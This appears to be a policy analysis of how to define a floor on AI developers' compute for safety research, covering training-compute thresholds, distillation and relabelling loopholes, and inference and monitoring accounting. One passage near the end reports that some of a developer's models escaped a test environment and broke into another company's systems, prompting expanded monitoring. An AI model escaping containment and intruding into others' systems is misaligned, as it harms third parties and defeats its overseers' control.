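The share for final training runs can exceed 100 percent, because most safety work happens outside those runs and so isn't part of the base. The bases in the first three rows include safety work, which keeps those shares from exceeding 100 percent. If the drafter added the 4 units of safety work to the final-training base, the share would fall from 61 percent to 38 percent. The 61 percent would also fall if final runs took more of the research compute, to 48 percent at Z.ai's proportion and 26 percent at MiniMax's.

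A drafter can convert a published figure in the same way. Multiplying a share of research compute by the fraction of all compute that goes to research gives a share of all compute. Dividing it by the fraction of research compute that goes to final training runs gives a percentage of those runs. Anthropic's 6 percent would be 4.1 percent of all compute if research took 68 percent of the company's chips, and 3 percent if research took half. It would be about 63 percent of final training runs at OpenAI's 2024 proportion and 27 percent at MiniMax's.

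### What counts as safety in the example

Counting all 4 units of other research as safety work is a simplification, because research can have little effect on capabilities without making models safer. Westover and Sheffield, for example, would also exempt narrow product development from the capabilities total. If half of the 4 units were product development, every safety share in the table's third column would halve, to 2 percent of all compute and 2.9 percent of research compute.

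Dean and Larsen propose that companies describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects from this category, chosen in proportion to the compute they use. If 15 of the 30 projects were safety research, outsiders could infer that safety took between a third and two thirds of the category's compute.

The capabilities total probably contains some safety work, because it includes research with both aims. The developer could meet a 20 percent floor on research compute by relabeling 15 percent of that total, or 9.6 units, as safety work, without changing the research itself.

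Safeguard classifiers raise a similar problem. If their 4 units count as safety work, the developer's safety share of all compute doubles to 8 percent. For research compute, the table's base also includes the classifiers, so the share is 8 units out of 72, or 11.1 percent. Adding them only to the safety total would give 11.8 percent.

The classifiers protect the public, but their compute tends to grow with the number of customers, so a rule that counts them lets a company meet part of its safety obligation by selling more of its product. Under Dean and Larsen's 20 percent cap, the classifiers grow to 11 units as customer service expands, and safety research also reaches 11 if all the other research is again safety work. Counting both gives 22 units, enough to meet a 20 percent floor on all compute, but safety research alone would fall far short.

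OpenAI has published a figure for another kind of safety compute, monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported on the new monitoring in August, when the company also paused some frontier training. The overhead is a percentage of the compute used for the monitored work. If monitoring uses 20 units of compute for every 100 units of that work, it makes up 16.7 percent of the two combined. Its share of the company's total compute depends on how much work OpenAI monitors.

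Suppose the developer in the example monitored all 64 units of its capabilities research at a 20 percent overhead, using 12.8 units of compute on additional chips. If the monitoring counted as both safety work and research compute, the developer's safety share would rise from 5.9 to 20.8 percent (16.8 of 80.8 units), enough to meet a 20 percent floor with no new safety research. If it monitored only a quarter of its capabilities research, the share would be about 10 percent.

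A developer that monitored all its capabilities research and did no safety research would still have a safety share of 16.7 percent. Monitoring may be well worth its cost, but if the floor is meant to make safety research keep pace with capabilities research, the drafter should leave monitoring and classifiers out of the safety total and set separate requirements for them.

### The figures a developer would have to publish

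Outsiders can calculate any of these shares only if a developer reports its compute in suitable categories. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests separating AI research, safety research and external inference. Those three categories are enough to calculate safety's share of research compute. Calculating safety's share of all compute also requires figures for idle chips, and for classifiers if no other category includes them.

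Dean and Larsen's disclosure includes both, but it combines final training runs with the rest of capabilities research. The 61 percent in the table therefore uses a proportion taken from OpenAI's 2024 spending. A regulator that based a floor on final training runs would need developers to report those runs separately and would have to define when a final run begins and ends.

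## Choosing between training runs and all research compute

A clear advantage of using final training runs as the base is that legislators have already written rules for counting them. Laws in the European Union and California use the number of calculations in a model's training to decide which models to regulate. A drafter could use the same number, which would add little work for companies that already calculate it. But the laws use it only to select models, and a count that works well for that purpose can still be a poor base for a percentage.

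### How the law counts training compute

Both laws count operations, which are single additions or multiplications. For most language models, a standard approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. A model with 400 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

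Article 51 of the EU AI Act creates a presumption that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. The total is cumulative. The Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, include three activities in it:

- pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text
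- fine-tuning, which is later training on smaller, specially prepared data
- generating synthetic data, which is training material that a model has produced

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models take the same approach. A developer that uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^24 to generate data and 1 × 10^24 for fine-tuning therefore crosses the threshold, although no single stage does so alone. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

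California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for good results) or other material modification by the developer. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so the same model can have different totals under the two laws. If training took 8 × 10^25 operations and generating synthetic data took another 3 × 10^25, the European total would be 1.1 × 10^26, while the developer could argue that the Californian total was only 8 × 10^25.

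### Why a coverage rule can make a poor base

A coverage rule decides whether a law applies to a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should use compute thresholds to detect models that may be risky and need further scrutiny. Evaluations and risk assessments then show what the developer should do about them. A rough count of compute is good enough for a coverage rule, because an error matters only when a model is close to the threshold, and the evaluations can correct it. A percentage floor has no later step that corrects errors, so if the base is 10 percent too low, the developer owes 10 percent less safety work.

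Adding up cumulative counts across a company's models also gives the wrong total when the models share pre-training. Suppose a developer spends 60 units of compute on pre-training, then makes two products from the result with 10 units of further training each. Each product's cumulative total is 70 units, which is the right number for judging how capable it might be. But the two totals add up to 140 units, while the developer used only 80, because the pre-training is counted twice. A 20 percent floor would require 28 units of safety work if the base were 140 and 16 if it were 80.

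Timing is also a problem, because a coverage rule applies to a model throughout its development, while a floor applies to a company over a reporting period. If a developer counted a training run only when it finished, a six-month run would add nothing to the base in the first quarter and everything in the second. A developer that kept updating one model without declaring it finished might never owe anything. Drafters can solve this by counting compute when the company uses it, but they then lose the per-model total that made the legal count convenient.

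Some measures can be used to set limits but can't serve as the base for a percentage floor. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. A company would cross each limit only after reaching a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Loss may help to decide when a floor should take effect, but it can't be the base because it isn't a resource that a company can allocate to safety.

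Total training compute has also become a less reliable way to identify frontier models. When Pistillo and Villalobos examined the thresholds in January 2025, no known model had crossed 10^26 operations. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 also took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. If Kaplan's figures include all the compute that California counts, those models don't meet the state's definition of a frontier model, however capable they are.

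The same figure shows how small a training base might be. In the previous section's cost example, 10^24 operations cost $2.2 million, so 10^26 would cost about $220 million. Even if Anthropic had trained four models with that much compute in the third quarter of 2026, the runs would have cost about $900 million, or 9 percent of the nearly $10 billion it spent on compute. A 20 percent floor on those runs would have required less than 2 percent of its compute spending. Newer chips would make the runs cheaper, and inefficient reinforcement learning would make them more expensive.

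Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which researchers find largely through experiments. A floor set as a percentage of the compute used in final training runs would not count those experiments. A developer could double its experiments and make much faster progress without having to do any more safety research.

### How to keep a training total low

Some techniques make a model more capable without adding much to its total training compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines fine-tuning, reusing an earlier model, expanding an earlier model, and using more inference. The paper is about thresholds, but each technique would also shrink a base made up of final training runs.

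Pistillo and Villalobos give the example of a developer whose existing model is just below a threshold. Training a stronger model from scratch would exceed the threshold, but if fine-tuning doesn't count, a large amount of it might produce a similar improvement without exceeding the threshold. Executive Order 14110, the US order that then required reports on models above 10^26 operations, did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning improves a language model by a statistically significant amount, about 2 percent, once it reaches 14.4 percent of the original training compute. They therefore recommended counting it above 15 percent.

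That exemption would let a developer exclude a lot of compute from the base. A developer could pre-train one model with 100 units of compute, then fine-tune six versions with 14 units each. The base would leave out all 84 units of fine-tuning because no single version exceeds 15 percent. Both the EU and California now count a developer's own fine-tuning from the first operation, and a drafter who did choose a training base should do the same.

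Reusing earlier models can save more compute. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Two related methods, kickstarting and reincarnation, use an earlier model's skills or stored training work to speed up the training of a new one. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for savings of up to about tenfold. A model trained this way with 2 × 10^24 operations might then count as 2 × 10^25 and fall under the EU rules. This adjustment makes sense for judging a model's capabilities, but it would make the base for a safety floor include computing that nobody did.

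*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, points out that the Chinese developer DeepSeek produced its V3 model partly by distilling its more powerful R1 model. The widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the compute that trained R1. Casper and colleagues call this the distillation loophole and warn that accounting standards may achieve little unless they close it.

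The loophole works particularly well against a floor on final runs. The developer in the previous section's example uses 6.5 of its 100 units for those runs. It could spend 5.5 units on a large teacher it never releases and the remaining unit on a student it sells. If it classified the teacher as an experiment, its base would fall from 6.5 units to 1, and a 20 percent floor would require 0.2 units of safety work instead of 1.3. A regulator could reply that a model built to generate training data is in internal use, which would make its training a final run too. The developer would then say that it built the teacher to test an idea, and the regulator would have to judge the developer's intentions.

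Model expansion means adding parameters to a trained model and continuing its training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute needed to train from scratch.

A developer can also train a smaller model and let it work longer on each answer. By one estimate, using 100 to 1,000 times the most efficient amount of inference usually cuts the training compute needed to about a hundredth. For mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times that amount usually cuts it to between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth. A company that answers billions of questions could hardly afford this much inference for each one, but it might use it for a few valuable tasks, such as internal research. Cutting 6.5 units of final runs to a hundredth would leave a base of 0.065 units.

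These are rough estimates. Pistillo and Villalobos note that they come from experiments not designed to measure savings, and that some of the techniques may work less well on current models. Most of the techniques are ordinary engineering methods that a company would use even without a floor. The company's base could therefore fall for good commercial reasons, and a regulator couldn't treat the fall as evidence of evasion.

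Almost none of this matters when the base is all research compute, because that total includes the teacher and the student, the first run and its expansion, and the internal inference that replaces training. A technique that saves compute would reduce the total only if the company left the freed chips idle or used them outside research. The company could still reduce the total by moving research into customer service or buying it from another company, which later sections cover.

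A drafter also cannot fix the narrower base by raising the percentage. Final runs accounted for 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, so a floor of 208 percent of final runs would have matched 20 percent of research compute there. At MiniMax, where final runs accounted for 22.6 percent, the same floor would have required 47 percent of research compute. Even at OpenAI, the 208 percent floor would no longer match 20 percent of research compute if the company moved most of a run into experiments.

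### Which accounting principles carry over

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for counting the compute and cost of developing a model. They designed these principles for thresholds, so a drafter has to check whether each one still makes sense for calculating a total.

| Principle | Does it suit a floor on research compute? |
|---|---|
| 1. Count everything the developer spends upstream of the final system | Yes, and the floor should also count research that leads to no model |
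| 2. Leave out existing open resources that the developer gets for free | Yes |
| 3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society | No |
| 4. Allow reasonable estimates | Yes, but with tighter limits on error |
| 5. Require itemized reports that an auditor can check | Yes |
| 6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute | In part |
| 7. Update thresholds and standards regularly | Yes, mainly for the definitions |

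The first principle closes the distillation loophole, because a teacher's training is upstream of the student. It also covers data preparation, as well as calculations that turn out to be unnecessary. Casper and colleagues criticize earlier guidance from an industry body and a European Commission draft for excluding work such as repeated calculations and abandoned branches of training. They admit that basic research is a gray area, since a company may use one finding in many models or in none. A floor on all research compute avoids that problem, because nobody has to assign an experiment to a particular model.

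A threshold needs an exception to the second principle. Otherwise, a developer could openly release a half-finished model, then build on it and claim that the earlier work was a free public resource. Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the developer itself released recently, for example in the six months before it began the new model. A floor doesn't need this exception if the developer counts compute in the period when the developer uses it, because the compute for the half-finished model is already in the accounts.

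The third principle would do harm if applied to a floor. It exempts work such as filtering child sexual abuse material from training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for threats to national security. Under a threshold, counting this work might discourage it, since it could push a model over the threshold. A floor already rewards safety work, and also removing that work from the base would reduce the requirement from 20 percent of the full base to 20 percent of what remains. But the evidence that Casper and colleagues require for the exemption would be useful for deciding what counts as safety work under a floor. A developer would have to justify, in a form an auditor could check, why an activity reduces risk without also increasing capabilities.

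They recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute because companies can trade one for the other. For example, paying people to write data is expensive but avoids the large amount of compute a model would use to generate it cheaply. A developer that replaced 10 units of data generation with human writers would reduce its research base from 68 units to 58, and its required safety work under a 20 percent floor from 13.6 units to 11.6. A second floor on spending would account for the change, but would also require the developer to value its staff and chips in money.

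The seventh principle matters less for the size of a floor than for the size of a threshold. A fixed number of operations becomes outdated as algorithms and chips improve, whereas a percentage of current compute adjusts automatically. The definitions still become outdated, and Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators revisit them every quarter or half year.

### Deciding which research counts as safety work

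Using all research compute as the base avoids having to separate final training runs from other research, but a floor still requires a line between safety work and everything else. Westover and Sheffield make the most detailed recent attempt to draw a similar line, defining capabilities activities for use in caps. They want the definition to slow progress, resist evasion, and be simple enough to apply that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even when they disagree about how much it helps capabilities. They don't expect the classification to match an activity's true effect, because they think the boundaries are too fuzzy.

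That definition exempts narrow safety research and narrow product development. Dean and Larsen instead list what capabilities work centrally includes: experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and the internal inference that supports any of these. They acknowledge many edge cases but think the exact line isn't very important, as long as a company can't make large capabilities gains from internal work it has classified as something else.

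Four common activities show how these rules would apply under a floor.

Interpretability research examines what happens inside a model, for example which internal patterns lead it to deceive a user. A project that only looks for deception counts as narrow safety work. If engineers use the same tools to find out which training data makes a model better at coding, that work counts as capabilities research. Because the method is the same, an auditor has to find out how the company used the results, which may not be known until months after the reporting period.

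Evaluations raise the same problem within a much shorter time. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is safety work. A coding test that a company runs every day to choose between training methods is part of developing the next model. A test of whether a model can do AI research could serve either purpose, because the company might use a high score to delay a release or to select the model that will write its code. A practical rule would count an evaluation as safety work only if the company states in advance which safety decision depends on it and does not use the scores to guide training.

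Reinforcement learning from feedback, in which people or other models judge a model's answers and training rewards the better ones, is harder to divide between safety and capabilities. Kaplan describes this stage as teaching models to solve science problems and write code, and also to be helpful, honest and harmless. If the accounting favors over-inclusion, a mixed training run counts entirely as capabilities work. A separate run that trains a model to refuse criminal requests could count as narrow safety work, which would give developers a reason to split safety training from the rest. Splitting it would make their accounts clearer, but training on everything together might produce a better-behaved model.

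A cap would probably exempt product tuning, such as adjusting a model to fill in one client's invoices, as narrow product development. But this tuning doesn't make AI safer, so a floor needs a third category for research that belongs in the base but earns no credit.

Small activities also need different treatment under a floor than under a cap. Westover and Sheffield would ignore them, which is reasonable for a cap. In the example developer's accounts, moving half a unit from capabilities research to safety would reduce the 64 units of capabilities research by less than 1 percent. But it would increase the 4 units of safety research by 12.5 percent and raise the safety share from 5.9 to 6.6 percent. A few dozen small projects could determine whether the developer complies, so an auditor can't ignore them all.

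Counting doubtful work as capabilities research also has drawbacks. It makes companies do less of that work under a cap, and under a floor it makes them prefer safety research that has no chance of improving a model, even when research with both aims would reduce more risk. For example, a method that makes models follow instructions more reliably might prevent many accidents and also sell more subscriptions, but a strict floor gives no credit for it. That may be acceptable, since the company has a commercial reason to do this work anyway, and the floor exists to pay for research that would otherwise be underfunded.

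### Counting only published work

AI Futures Project's proposed publication rule would avoid most of these judgments. An auditor would only check that a company had published its safety work. The company would have little reason to present capabilities research as safety work, since its rivals would get the results too.

Companies would publish all results by default, and all code apart from approved exceptions, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Safety researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more in individual cases. The auditors would see the complete records and have to make sure companies published any progress on capabilities.

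AI Futures Project itself raises the main objection, which is that publication can make the research less relevant. If a company had to publish all its code and intermediate results, it might not let safety researchers use its newest algorithms. They would then study older or simpler systems, whose failures may differ from those of the models that matter most. Allowing more exceptions to the publication rule would make the research more realistic, but would also give the company more opportunities to hide capabilities work. AI Futures Project is unsure how many exceptions to allow.

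The incentive is also weaker under a floor than it appears. A company subject to a floor has to spend the compute on something it can publish, so it is choosing between published safety research and published capabilities research. The capabilities research might still benefit the company. A method that halved the cost of running models would help every competitor, but it would also cut the company's own bills and might attract new customers to the whole industry. The company would also know the results before anyone else. Publication removes much of the advantage over competitors, which is probably the largest part of the reward, but some of the reward remains.

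As an alternative, AI Futures Project suggests keeping the research private and relying on auditors. The auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using any capabilities insights in its frontier models. The government would then adjust the floor based on those gains. Researchers could work on the newest systems without exposing them, but the auditors would have to make the kind of judgment that publication was supposed to avoid.

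Under either approach, companies will keep the rest of their research secret, so an auditor still has to measure the base from internal records.

### Relabelling under a Chinese tax rule

Relabelling is predictable but hard to measure, and no AI developer has yet been subject to a binding safety floor. The closest evidence comes from a Chinese tax cut for companies whose research spending exceeds a set share of their sales, which Chen, Liu and colleagues studied in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (*American Economic Review*, 2021).

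From 2008, a qualifying company paid 15 percent tax on its profits instead of the standard 25 percent. Along with other conditions, it had to spend a minimum share of its sales on research: 6 percent if its sales were below 50 million yuan, 4 percent if they were between 50 and 200 million, and 3 percent if they were higher. The lower rate applied to all of the company's profits, so a small increase in research spending could cut its tax bill substantially if it brought the company up to the threshold.

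A company with sales of 100 million yuan, profits of 10 million and research spending of 3.5 million would need another 500,000 yuan of research to reach 4 percent, and the lower tax rate would save it about 1 million yuan. It could get the tax cut for almost nothing by relabeling 500,000 yuan of office costs as research. To qualify by shrinking the base instead, it would have to hide 12.5 million yuan of sales.

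Tax records show that many companies responded by reporting research spending at or just above the threshold for their size, while unusually few reported slightly less, a pattern economists call bunching. Some of these companies had really increased their research, but others had changed only their accounts. Chinese accounting rules placed research spending under administrative expenses, which made it easy to reclassify other costs under that heading as research. At the thresholds, the remaining administrative expenses dropped sharply as a share of sales, which a real increase in research would not by itself explain.

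Chen, Liu and colleagues then fitted a model of companies' decisions to the data and estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2 percent of reported research. The figure depends on the model's assumptions, since nobody inspected the companies' laboratories. If an AI developer relabelled the same proportion of its reported safety work, a reported safety share of 20 percent would mean a real share of about 15 percent. A regulator would need a floor of about 26 percent to get 20 percent in practice, and the higher floor would give developers more reason to relabel.

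The proportion could be higher or lower in AI. Office costs and laboratory work are fairly easy to tell apart, whereas safety and capabilities research often use the same people, code and chips. But China's tax authorities had to deal with thousands of companies, while a floor for frontier developers would cover perhaps five or ten, few enough for auditors to read the records of individual projects.

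The Chinese results aren't a reason to give up on minimum shares. About three quarters of the reported research was real, and in the study's simulations, thresholds worked better than ordinary tax credits where relabelling was common. An ordinary credit pays for every yuan a company reports, whether or not the research took place.

They also suggest how to choose which accounts to inspect. The relabelling showed up because researchers could compare research spending with the other costs under the same heading. A developer's disclosure could list research with both aims alongside pure safety research. If the safety share then rose to just over 20 percent while research with both aims fell by the same amount, the developer might have moved researchers to new projects or only renamed the old ones. An auditor could find out by comparing the projects' code and datasets before and after the change.

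## Deciding whether customer service and internal use count

If the base is all research compute, a drafter still has to define what counts as research, and this is hardest for inference. A chip does the same calculations whether the model is answering a customer, writing code for an engineer or producing data to train its successor, so the distinction depends on how the output is used. A drafter can avoid the problem by counting all inference, or write rules to separate research from other uses.

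### The case for counting customer service

The main advantage of counting all compute is that a developer cannot lower its safety requirement by relabeling research as customer service. If the example developer relabels 20 of its 68 units of research this way, a floor of 20 percent of research compute requires 9.6 units of safety work instead of 13.6. A floor of 20 percent of all compute requires 20 units whether or not the developer relabels anything. To check the all-compute floor, an auditor needs to know only how much compute the developer used and how much of it went to safety work.

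The obligation also grows with the business. A company with a billion users can do more damage with a faulty model than one with a million, and it has more revenue to spend on preventing that. Under a research floor, a company could grow from a million users to a billion without having to do any more safety research.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because safety research doesn't have to grow with the number of users. If researchers find out why a model deceives people and fix the cause, the fix works in every copy. Monitoring the copies does take more work as use grows, but a drafter can require that separately.

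### The case against

A floor on all compute requires more safety work from developers that use more compute to serve customers, even if their research compute is the same. Suppose three developers each use 60 units of compute for research, including safety research. One keeps its models internal and has no customers, one uses another 40 units to serve customers, and one uses another 140. A 20 percent floor on all compute requires 12, 20 and 40 units of safety work. If each developer does this work within its 60 units, they have 48, 40 and 20 units left for capabilities research.

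It also requires a developer to add a quarter of a unit of safety work for each unit of new chips it uses, whether for serving customers or for capabilities research. A research floor requires this only for chips used for research. IFP's criteria for good policy include minimizing delay to the spread of existing AI, and requiring more safety work whenever a developer adds chips to serve customers works against that.

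By You's estimate, Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 is close to $40 billion a year. A fifth of that is about $8 billion. After another year of fourfold growth, the floor would require about $32 billion, even if the company had used all the new compute to answer customers.

Some evidence also suggests that research compute is the quantity to watch. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, attributed 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that this leaves out how much the company would have expanded its research compute to make use of that help. Accounting for the expansion brings AI's share below half, which Tadepalli concludes favors rules that restrict research compute. The argument depends on a model of how labor and compute combine, but it gives a reason to tie safety work to research rather than to sales.

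Counting compute that serves customers is also difficult in practice, because cloud companies sell access to developers' models too. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), including or excluding the chips that serve the cloud companies' customers could change estimates of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute by around 10 to 25 percent. The developer may not control those chips, in which case it can't move them to research. A base limited to research mostly avoids this problem.

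### What each percentage rewards

In Dean and Larsen's capped example, safety's share is 37 percent of research compute but only 11 percent of all compute, again assuming that all the research outside capabilities is safety work.

Safety work grows to 2.75 times its original size, which accounts for the whole rise in the all-compute share. The research share rises further because total research shrinks from 68 units to 30. The last two rows of the table show these effects separately.

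| Allocation | Capabilities research | Safety research | Share of research compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | 4 | 5.9% | 4% |
| Reallocated | 19 | 11 | 36.7% | 11% |
| Capabilities cut, no safety work added | 19 | 4 | 17.4% | 4% |
| Safety work added, capabilities not cut | 64 | 11 | 14.7% | 11% |

The all-compute share measures how much of a company's total compute goes to safety. It is 11 percent whether or not the company cuts capabilities research by 45 units. The research share measures the balance between safety and capabilities research, so a company can triple it by cutting capabilities research, without adding any safety work.

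After the reallocation, the developer is still 9 units short of a 20 percent floor on all compute, although it does more than half as much safety research as capabilities research. Under a 20 percent floor on research compute, it could reduce its safety research from 11 units to 4.75, barely more than it did before the reallocation, and still comply.

The narrower base therefore does little to guarantee the amount of safety research once a separate cap has shrunk capabilities research. A drafter who pairs this base with a cap could raise the floor. With 19 units of capabilities research, a floor of 37 percent would preserve the 11 units of safety research.

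A company may also prefer cutting capabilities research to adding safety work. This isn't necessarily evasion, since the resulting delay has value of its own in Gan's model. The cut helps the company meet a research floor but not an all-compute floor.

### How inference becomes research

A research base works only if it includes the inference that improves models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws built around ever larger pre-training runs would lose their force as companies turned to other methods, such as letting models reason longer before they answer, and suggested that regulators also monitor inference compute. A safety floor that counts training but ignores inference has the same weakness.

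Reinforcement learning is the clearest case. A company gives a model a problem, such as a program to repair, and the model attempts it many times. These attempts are inference. A grader, which may be a set of tests or another model, scores the attempts, and the company trains the model to make the better ones more likely. It repeats this on thousands of other problems.

The attempts can use more compute than the training. Running a model takes roughly 2 operations per parameter for each token, while training takes about 6. If the model makes 16 attempts of equal length at a problem and trains on the best two, the attempts take 32 units of compute and the training takes 12. A base that counted only the training would leave out nearly three quarters of the compute.

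Synthetic data follows a similar path. A model writes solutions, explanations or conversations, the company discards the poor ones, and a new model trains on the rest. *notes on software based compute usage verification* describes this as a possible risk of letting chip owners run approved models freely, because inference on a fairly harmless model might produce data good enough to train a highly capable one.

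Customer traffic takes longer to become research. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix some code, rejects two attempts and accepts the third. The company has provided a service, and it also has a problem with one good answer and two bad ones. It may store the conversation and, months later, train on it directly or on another model's paraphrase of it. Dean and Larsen count the inference as "trained on" in either case.

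Lifland points out that a company could also use its publicly available models to do AI research and then sneak the results back in. For example, an engineer might design an experiment through an ordinary customer account, and the company's books would list the chips used as customer service. An outside company could also do the work, but that raises the separate question of whose computers count.

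### Handling customer traffic that feeds training

Dean and Larsen's proposed log has a field for whether each inference job feeds into training. A drafter could use that field to find the jobs that do and count them as research. In the reallocated example, 1 of the 52 units of customer service feeds training, so the research base would rise from 30 units to 31, and safety's share would fall from 36.7 to 35.5 percent.

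The effect is small only because little of the traffic feeds training. If 30 of the 52 units fed training, the research base would be 60 units, and a 20 percent floor would require 12 units of safety work instead of 6. The developer, with 11, would fall one unit short.

The rule also has to specify how much traffic counts when a company searches all of its conversations and trains on the best few. If the company uses 52 units to serve customers and selects conversations that took 1 unit to produce, 1 unit appears in the log as research. But those conversations are valuable partly because the company had 52 units' worth to choose from. Counting all 52 units would raise the base to 82 units and lower safety's share to 13.4 percent.

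Counting only the conversations the company selects is usually fairer, since customers would have asked their questions anyway. The computing used to search and filter the conversations is already research. The main exception is a service the company offers free or at a loss to collect data. An auditor could look for unusually cheap products whose terms allow training on conversations, and count those in full.

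Timing is also a difficulty, because a company may serve a customer in January and decide in June to train on the conversation. A regulator could reopen January's accounts, but it would be simpler to add the original computing to the base in June, when the data enters training. The company would then have no reason to delay the decision until after an audit.

Some customers have agreements that forbid the company to keep their data. The log of this traffic would record the account, model, chips and number of tokens, but not the conversation. A company that honors the agreement can't train on the data, so the traffic belongs with customer service. But the auditor can't read the conversations to confirm that no employee was using the account for research, and would have to check who holds the account.

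AI Futures Project prefers a ban under which companies would agree not to train on customer data or any other data they retain from external inference, and not to buy AI-generated data. If penalties were harsh enough, employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to enforce the ban, though the project would prefer auditors with nearly as much access as employees.

A ban removes the need to measure how much traffic feeds training. It also deprives developers of evidence about how their models fail in real use, including examples of misuse that help train better safeguards. An exception for safety training would recover some of that benefit, but it would again require separating safety from capabilities.

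The ban makes most sense alongside AI Futures Project's minimum for external inference. That rule gives a company credit for serving customers, so without a ban it could meet the minimum while using its service to generate data in bulk. A safety floor gives no such credit, so counting the traffic as research is enough. The company then has to do more safety work if it uses the data, whereas a ban would also forbid harmless uses.

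### Three rules for internal inference

Internal inference is already substantial. According to OpenAI, by mid-August 2026 the median member of its research organization, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000. These figures use the prices customers pay, so the chips themselves presumably cost less.

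The category includes ordinary office work as well as coding agents, evaluations and data generation. A lawyer may use the same model to summarize a contract, and a recruiter may use it to draft a job ad.

A drafter could count all of this as research, count it by purpose, or count it by the job it starts. Suppose a developer uses 20 units for internal inference, divided as follows.

| Use | Count all | Count by purpose | Count by the job it starts |
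|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents that launch research jobs | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Agents that help plan research but launch nothing | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Data generation for training | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Evaluations | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Office use | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total in the base | 20 | 18 | 13 |
| Safety work required by a 20% floor | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |

Counting all internal use avoids arguments within the company over which uses count, but it overcounts somewhat. In this example, 2 units of office work add 0.4 units to the obligation. The rule also gives employees a reason to move their work to customer accounts, so it has to treat an employee's use as internal whichever service handles it. An auditor could compare a list of staff accounts with Dean and Larsen's log, which records the key or login behind each external request.

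Counting by purpose gives the most accurate total if everyone classifies honestly. It is also the easiest rule to manipulate, because a single session may repair both the billing system and the software that runs experiments. Automated sorting can help. OpenAI has used a classification by Epoch AI to divide its coding agents' output among research activities such as design, building, running experiments and analysis. But this sorts the work only by activity, and an agent that writes code for an experiment does much the same thing whether the experiment makes a model safer or more capable.

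Classifying internal inference by the job it starts relies on records rather than judgment. Dean and Larsen's log links each internal inference entry to the research jobs it launched, and each research job to the agent that started it. If an agent launches a large training run, the agent's own compute counts in the same category as the run. Data generation starts no job, but the log marks it as feeding into training.

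This rule misses work that leaves no such trace. An agent could spend a week designing a better training method, and a person could then enter the command that tests it. A coding test could determine which model the company develops further without launching anything. The drafter also has to say how to divide an agent's hours if it starts one small safety experiment and one large capabilities experiment. Dividing them in proportion to the computing each experiment uses would at least prevent a company from earning much credit with a token safety job.

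Counting all internal inference is the best of the three options for the base. It fits with Westover and Sheffield, who would rather include some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. A developer with a lot of ordinary office use could exclude it by running it on separate accounts with no access to research code, data or clusters.

Under a 20 percent floor, a mistake in the safety total matters five times as much as a mistake of the same size in the base, so the drafter should be stricter about what counts toward the safety total. An agent's computing should count as safety work only if the developer can name the safety project it served and any jobs the agent launched were also safety research.

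The same records would help with rules about which models a company may use for research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare a cap on capabilities compute with a lag, which would restrict a company's AI research to using models at least a certain number of months old. They judge caps about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. Lifland notes that enforcing a lag on internal use also requires auditors to tell internal work from external work and to account for all the compute.

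### The status of monitoring and safeguard classifiers

In August 2026, after some of its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI expanded the automated monitoring that alerts staff to dangerous behavior by its models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring overhead is roughly 20 percent, applies only to the inference being monitored, and varies a lot between training and evaluation.

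How much monitoring could add to a company's safety share therefore depends on how much of its research is inference. If inference makes up three quarters of the example developer's original 64 units of capabilities research, monitoring it takes 9.6 units of new chips. Counting those units as both research and safety work raises the safety share of research compute from 5.9 to 17.5 percent. Counting the 4 units of safeguard classifiers the same way raises the share to 21.6 percent, enough to meet a 20 percent floor.

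Under a 5 percent floor, a developer with no safety research would comply if it monitored inference amounting to just over a quarter of its capabilities compute. Its monitoring and the credit it received for it would both grow as it ran more agents.

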